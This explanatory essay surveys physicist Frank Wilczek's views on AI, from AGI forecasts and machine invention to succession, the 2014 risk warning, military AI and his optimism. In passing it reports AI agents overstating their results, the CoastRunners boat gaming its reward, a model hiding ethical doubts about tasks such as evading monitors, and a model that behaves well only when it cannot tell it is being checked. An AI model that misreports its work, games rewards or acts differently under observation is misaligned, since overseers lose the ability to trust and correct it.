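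Both men have a stake in AI's success, but the recent record of such forecasts is fairly good. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with eighteen months of results. The public and professional forecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised in six months took six to eighteen. If the same ratio applied to Hassabis's forecast, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, although the rule may well fail for forecasts that span years.

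Minimal AGI would only match an ordinary person, but Wilczek was talking about machines that surpass human intelligence. He could still be right about "decades", since two decades from his talk is 2039. "Centuries" now looks very unlikely. His 2006 forecast has held up better than his 2019 one because it set a deadline of 2106 and did not depend on any particular obstacle.

### Inventing chess

In 2016 Wilczek called machines "poorly motivated and incurious", and nearly ten years later he still thought ChatGPT lacked curiosity. The milestone he gave Charitos was an AI that invents chess, which he thinks would mark a shift to "something closer to artificial wisdom". He expects machines to develop genuine curiosity and some self-awareness, and then perhaps to be drawn to beauty as a guide to truth.

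Taken literally, the milestone is too hard, because no single human invented chess, which players developed over many centuries. It is also too easy, because in 2007 Ludi, a program by the computer scientist Cameron Browne, invented a board game that a publisher later sold. In that game, Yavalath, a player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. Ludi combined pieces of existing games and tested the results by playing them, but Browne had supplied the criteria for a good game. Wilczek seems to want a machine that works out for itself what is worth making.

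*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an easier test of invention, which Epoch AI ran in October 2026. AI agents had to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. In the humans' technique, an AI teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the humans' technique produced, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the agents' reports made their results sound better than they were. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the technique.

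Machines that settle famous problems in mathematics do badly at this, probably because a proof checker can quickly and reliably show whether an attempt has worked, whereas testing a new training technique takes a slow, expensive experiment whose results can be hard to interpret. But Epoch compared the agents with only one human invention, so the 15% doesn't measure machine inventiveness in general.

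Hassabis has proposed a harder test, closer to what Wilczek has in mind, which Kanchwala calls the Einstein Test. An AI would pass if it came up with general relativity knowing only what people knew in 1911. Einstein had little experimental evidence and relied heavily on principle, so a machine that passed would probably need something like the taste that Wilczek calls a sense of beauty, a liking for ideas that are symmetrical and give back more than one puts in. That taste might also mislead a machine, as it did Wilczek. It is part of why he expected the Large Hadron Collider to find a family of new particles predicted by supersymmetry, a theory he found beautiful, but the collider has found none of them so far.

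### Would succession be good?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that succession is inevitable and that people should welcome and prepare for it rather than resist it. The physicist Max Tegmark disagrees. His essay in *Possible Minds*, which also contains Wilczek's "The Unity of Intelligence", is titled "Let's Aspire to More Than Making Ourselves Obsolete". Wilczek shares some of Sutton's enthusiasm, but he mostly predicts succession without urging anyone to bring it about.

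Parents are glad when their children outdo them, and people might feel the same about machines they have made and taught. That is a better reason to welcome such machines than inevitability, which is a weak reason to welcome anything. But parents usually hope their children will carry on at least some of what they care about, and Wilczek's 2006 essay gives an example of successors who might not.

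The example comes from his discussion of the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about aliens, "Where are they?" Wilczek reasons that the galaxy probably has many millions of Earth-like planets. A civilization needs only about a hundred years of modern technology to become visible from far away, which is one ten-millionth of the billion years complex life has had to evolve on Earth. Small accidents could easily have made that century come a billion years earlier on some other planet. Many civilizations should therefore have become visible long ago, yet astronomers see none. Wilczek lists the usual explanations, such as that intelligent life is rare or destroys itself, but then suggests that aliens exist and are hiding.

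Quantum minds might have to hide, because heat and disturbance ruin their computations, so they would do best in the cold and dark. Or they might prefer to be quiet. Natural selection gave humans drives that keep them busy with the outside world, such as avoiding danger, finding mates and raising children. A designed mind need not have these drives. If its goal were to reach the best possible inner state, it could find a moment of perfect bliss and replay it forever.

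Wilczek returned to the silence of aliens in a February 2018 *Wall Street Journal* column, "Intelligent life elsewhere? Maybe it's hiding", which he lists in *Publications in the Wall Street Journal*. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) notes that he still did not believe life was unusual. The column offered a different reason for the silence, which Nicholas Carr summarized in Rough Type's *AI: the Ziggy Stardust Syndrome*. The parts of a mind have to exchange signals, and no signal can travel faster than light. Light covers only three centimetres in one step of a computer that takes 10 billion steps a second. The faster a mind thinks, the smaller it has to be to avoid waiting for signals between its parts, so very advanced minds might be too small to see.

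These ideas can explain the silence only if they apply to almost every civilization. If just one in a thousand preferred to spread out, astronomers might well have noticed it. Small or blissful minds could also have reasons to expand, since they would need energy and might want to protect themselves or make more of their kind. A simpler explanation is that nobody is there. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that scientists know so little about how often life and intelligence arise that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone.

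The blissful successors are a hard case for anyone who welcomes succession, whether or not any aliens have become like them. They would descend from humans and surpass them, and might be happier than any human has been. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters should find this wonderful, provided the machines can feel anything, but someone who also values discovery, friendship or raising children would see it as the end of most of what made human life worthwhile. In 2006 Wilczek compared it to the temptation of Faust, who wagers his soul that he will never want a moment to last. He wrote more favorably in 2015, listing the replaying of "especially enjoyable episodes" among the "strange new possibilities for the life of mind".

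Wilczek now hopes that machine minds will love beauty, and he told Charitos that they will if people teach them to. Loving beauty alone would not save them from Faust's temptation, because Faust must not say to the moment, "Stay now! You are so beautiful!" Curiosity would protect them better, since a curious mind wants to see what comes next.

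## The dangers he names, and how his optimism fits the 2014 warning

Wilczek's best-known statement about AI is much gloomier than his essays. He made it in an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. The *Huffington Post* published the article in April 2014, and the *Independent* published it on 1 May. The *Independent* version opens with the film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and warns that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake people have ever made.

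In the 2014 warning, Wilczek and his co-authors wrote that the benefits of AI could be enormous. They argued that everything civilization offers comes from human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. They hoped for an end to war, disease and poverty. Creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, they wrote, but "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They arranged those risks by date. Armies were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Later, AI might bring great wealth and great upheaval to the economy. Later still, machines might repeatedly improve their own design until they could outwit financial markets, manipulate political leaders and invent weapons that people could not understand.

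The 2014 warning includes an argument that sounds very like Wilczek, that no law of physics prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does. He usually uses this idea to argue that machines can have minds. Here it meant that nobody can count on physics to keep machines weaker than people.

In the most quoted passage, the authors imagine a superior alien civilization sending word that it will arrive in a few decades, and ask whether we would reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought the world was treating AI more or less this way. Moss (2014), announcing the article for Cambridge's philosophers, described it as a call for more research on the possible risks, and the authors did not ask anyone to stop building AI. They complained that little serious work was going on outside a few non-profit institutes. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell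 advised one of these institutes, in Cambridge, and Tegmark had co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute, whose scientific advisory board Wilczek also joined.

### Why he fears machine soldiers most

In "Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence", which he wrote alone in 2015, Wilczek denied that AI is "the product of an alien invasion". He headed this observation "They are Us", because AI reflects the values of the culture that makes it. The remark was about where AI comes from, so it doesn't take back the 2014 comparison, which was about how little people were preparing. If anything, people have less excuse for failing to prepare for something they are building themselves.

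His own account of the danger starts from the philosopher David Hume's claim that reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions. By "passions" Hume meant roughly any motivation that does not come from reasoning. In his view, reason can tell you how to get what you want, but not what to want. Wilczek thought this was as true of machines as of people, and summed it up as "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior". If he is right, a machine will not become kinder just by becoming cleverer, which rules out the optimistic argument that a superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field, would be wise enough to treat people well.

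Wilczek was most alarmed by artificial soldiers, drones and other autonomous military systems. Their makers would want them to be alert to threats and good at fighting them. He wrote that these traits are sensible to want, but that they turn into paranoia and aggression if they go even slightly wrong. Researchers might find that they had helped to create armies of "powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs".

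A warning system can raise false alarms even when it works as designed. Suppose its designers treat missing a real attack as a thousand times worse than raising a false alarm. It should then sound the alarm whenever it estimates the chance of an attack at more than about one in a thousand, so it will often sound the alarm when there is almost certainly no attack. This is tolerable if a person then checks. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. False alarms are much less tolerable if the system retaliates automatically, especially if the other side has a similar system that treats the retaliation as an attack.

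Wilczek thought incentives could go wrong in many ways, but considered this the most plausible. Armies have vast resources, invest heavily in AI and feel compelled to compete with one another. He noted drily that competing means anticipating threats and preparing to combat them, which is the same thinking he feared in the machines.

He may also have proposed, as a remedy, that AI researchers pledge to abstain from secret research. Unearned Wisdom's *Frank Wilczek (What to think about machines that think)*, an anonymous summary named after the book that collected the 2015 essays, attributes this proposal to him. The text on Edge does not include it, so it is best to treat the proposal as unconfirmed.

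### "Very optimistic in general"

In January 2021 Jenkins quoted the 2014 sentence about the last event in human history to Wilczek and asked whether he was optimistic or pessimistic. Wilczek said he was "obsessed" by artificial intelligence. He expected that machines with richer senses and more freedom to explore would develop something like emotions, and eventually personalities and desires. He told Jenkins that they would be people, and that humans would have to be very careful to make sure they were "civilised people" who could be friends rather than enemies.

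Jenkins then asked whether we are doing enough to make sure of that. Wilczek didn't quite answer. He said that if we're careful, "the work will teach us how to do it", and that he was therefore "very optimistic in general". But he added that AI is dangerous, like nuclear technology, and that people have to manage the bad while they benefit from the good. He then turned to military AI, which he said was training new minds to be "paranoiac", to worry about threats and react to them strongly. After that he became more hopeful again, saying that AI could be a wonderful benefit if people do things right.

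So his optimism was about what care could achieve. He did not say that people were taking enough of it.

His aim had also shifted. In 2014 he and his co-authors had asked whether anyone would be able to control AI in the long run. In 2021 he talked about civilizing it, which differs from control because nobody controls a civilized adult. Most people behave decently because they have absorbed their society's rules, and the police and courts deal with many of those who haven't. If machines are going to be people, civilizing them is a more attractive goal than controlling them, and it fits the "mutually beneficial relationships" he hoped for. It is also riskier. Good parents sometimes raise bad children, and society copes because one person can usually do only limited damage. A machine far more capable than any human, or one that its owner can copy a million times, could do much more.

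### Did he change his mind?

One could read the 2021 answer as a retreat from the warning, but the dates don't support this. Wilczek was already hopeful about machine minds in 2006, eight years before the article. He warned about military AI in 2015 and 2021, and in his 2019 talk he called military demand for AI "worrisome", because the goals that armies give their machines could easily go awry. He has also signed at least three public statements since 2014, all organized by the Future of Life Institute:

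- In January 2015 he signed an open letter on making AI safe and useful, according to The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015). The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), asked for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want them to do.
- In July 2015 he signed a letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". His name is in Gizmodo's *Leading Experts Sign an Open Letter Calling For a Ban* and in the list of signatories in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*.
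- In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists him among the Nobel laureates who signed.

A signature doesn't prove that someone agrees with every word. But if Wilczek's position has changed since 2014, it has become more cautious, from asking for research to supporting a prohibition.

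Another possibility is that in 2014 he put his name to words that others had written. The sentence about civilization being a product of human intelligence reappears almost word for word in the January 2015 letter, which lists Tegmark as its contact, so Tegmark seems more likely than Wilczek to have drafted that sentence. The passage about machines explosively improving themselves also doesn't sound much like Wilczek, who said in 2019 that he did not think a singularity was imminent. But he could have thought one was possible without thinking it was imminent, and when Jenkins quoted the article to him as his own, he did not distance himself from it.

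The best explanation is that he held both views all along. In 2014 he and his co-authors said that AI might end human history *unless* people learn to avoid the risks, and in 2021 he said that it could be wonderful *if* they do things right. These statements are compatible, just as a surgeon can call an operation dangerous and still expect it to succeed. But they don't amount to optimism, which also requires reasons to think that people will be careful and that being careful will be enough.

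Wilczek's 2025 signature on the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the hardest part to reconcile with his optimism. At around the same time, he was telling Charitos that ChatGPT had changed his life. That is consistent with the statement, whose preamble welcomes AI tools and objects only to superintelligence. But in 2021 he had looked forward to "new kinds of minds that are better than human" and said that people should use their knowledge to augment both themselves and the machines. Russell, who also signed, told Hardin that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. On that reading, Wilczek can support it and still hope for such minds later.

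The statement fits less clearly with his faith in learning from the work. To agree that superintelligence is safe before anyone has built it, scientists would presumably have to learn from weaker systems. Whether that is good enough is one of the main things his optimism depends on.

### Having enough time

In 2019 Wilczek called it "fortunate" that machines would take decades or centuries to overtake people, because the delay would give both sides time to "evolve morality". That forecast now looks too slow. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders warned that they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to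 develop ways of deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

Wilczek could reasonably reply that if time is short, people can gain more by slowing down, as the statement he signed in 2025 would require. But that would change the basis of his optimism. In 2019 he thought the engineering was hard enough to provide the time, whatever anyone decided. Now governments and companies, many of them competing with one another, would have to agree to slow down.

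### Teaching machines to be good

In 2019 Wilczek called the idea of programming morality "very misguided". People can walk, talk and see in three dimensions without knowing how they do it. They understand even less about what morality is or how they learn it, but he thought they learn it by dealing with the world and with each other, and he expected machines to learn it the same way. When the physicist Seth Lloyd joked that people should practise being nice to AIs before letting them appoint the president, Wilczek agreed and recommended humility.

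He was right that nobody can write morality down as a complete set of rules, and today's language models do get most of their behaviour from training. But a learner picks up what the training rewards, which may not be what the teacher meant. Hume's point about motivation implies that a cleverer learner will not necessarily correct the mistake.

In a well-known example from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a video game in which players try to finish a boat race ahead of their rivals. The researchers rewarded the program for its score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. The program found a place where it could go in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race, but it scored more points than human players usually did.

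Strangely, the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved, for example, teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought it would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. The model had apparently learned something like scruples, but had not learned to be honest about them, as a civilized colleague would be.

Wilczek could fairly cite the boat race as an example of people learning how to do the work by doing it. The researchers saw what had gone wrong and told others, and because the race was simulated, the failure did no physical damage. His approach requires only that people can correct machines, even if the machines behave badly at first.

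### Mistakes people can survive

This reply works only if the mistakes are small enough to learn from. "The work will teach you how to do it" is one of Wilczek's favourite mottos, and it has served him well in physics, where mistakes do little harm. He told Charitos that he worked out asymptotic freedom in several independent ways because he did not yet trust any single calculation. If the results had differed, he would have lost a few more weeks as a graduate student.

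Self-driving cars are a harder case, because people can die. When the political scientist Robert Axelrod brought them up at the 2019 talk, people argued about how safe they were, and Wilczek said it illustrated the danger of trying to solve complicated problems without practical experience. That seems right for cars, because the survivors of a fatal crash and everyone else can still fix the software. But if an event turned out to be the last in human history, nobody would be left to apply the lesson.

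If smaller failures come first, people will probably learn a lot from them, but what they learn from one machine may not apply to the next. A weak model might behave well only because it cannot tell when anyone is checking its work. Someone could test it carefully, find nothing to worry about, and still be unprepared for a more capable successor that can tell when it is being checked.

Wilczek's comparison with nuclear technology has the same problem. Engineers have learned a lot from accidents at power stations, but nobody can learn by trial and error how to survive an all-out nuclear war. In an undated interview with Science News, probably from 2022 because it congratulates him on that year's Templeton Prize, he said that thinking about how a small nuclear war might grow had literally kept him up at night. He also mentioned climate change but not AI, though one answer is weak evidence that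 AI didn't worry him. His answer does suggest that the comparison is less comforting than it sounds, since he wanted people to manage AI like a danger that had kept him awake.

The two dangers may also merge. Clarke reports that Nobel laureates and other experts who met near Rome in July 2026 called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command and launch nuclear weapons.

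### Restraining the armies

In 2015 Wilczek wrote that avoiding an army of paranoiacs would take "careful restraint and tact" from researchers. In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic tried such restraint by seeking assurances that the US government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic went to court, arguing that the government was retaliating against it for its views.

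The government's position has some merit, since no army wants a supplier to decide how it may use its equipment in the middle of a war. The dispute doesn't show that anyone is training paranoid machines, but it makes "They are Us" less reassuring, because the company that made the machine and the army that wanted to use it disagreed about which values the machine should serve.

Researchers can also act together, as Wilczek did when he signed the letter against autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) notes that chemists and biologists broadly supported the agreements that prohibited chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists supported the treaties banning blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. These precedents are his best reason for hope about armies, because governments accepted those limits while still competing with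 one another.

The same letter gives a reason to expect that limits on AI weapons would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so the signatories expected them to become cheap and spread everywhere, like the Kalashnikov rifle. Inspectors can count missiles and look for enriched uranium, but a drone that waits for a human decision may differ only in its software from one that picks its own targets.
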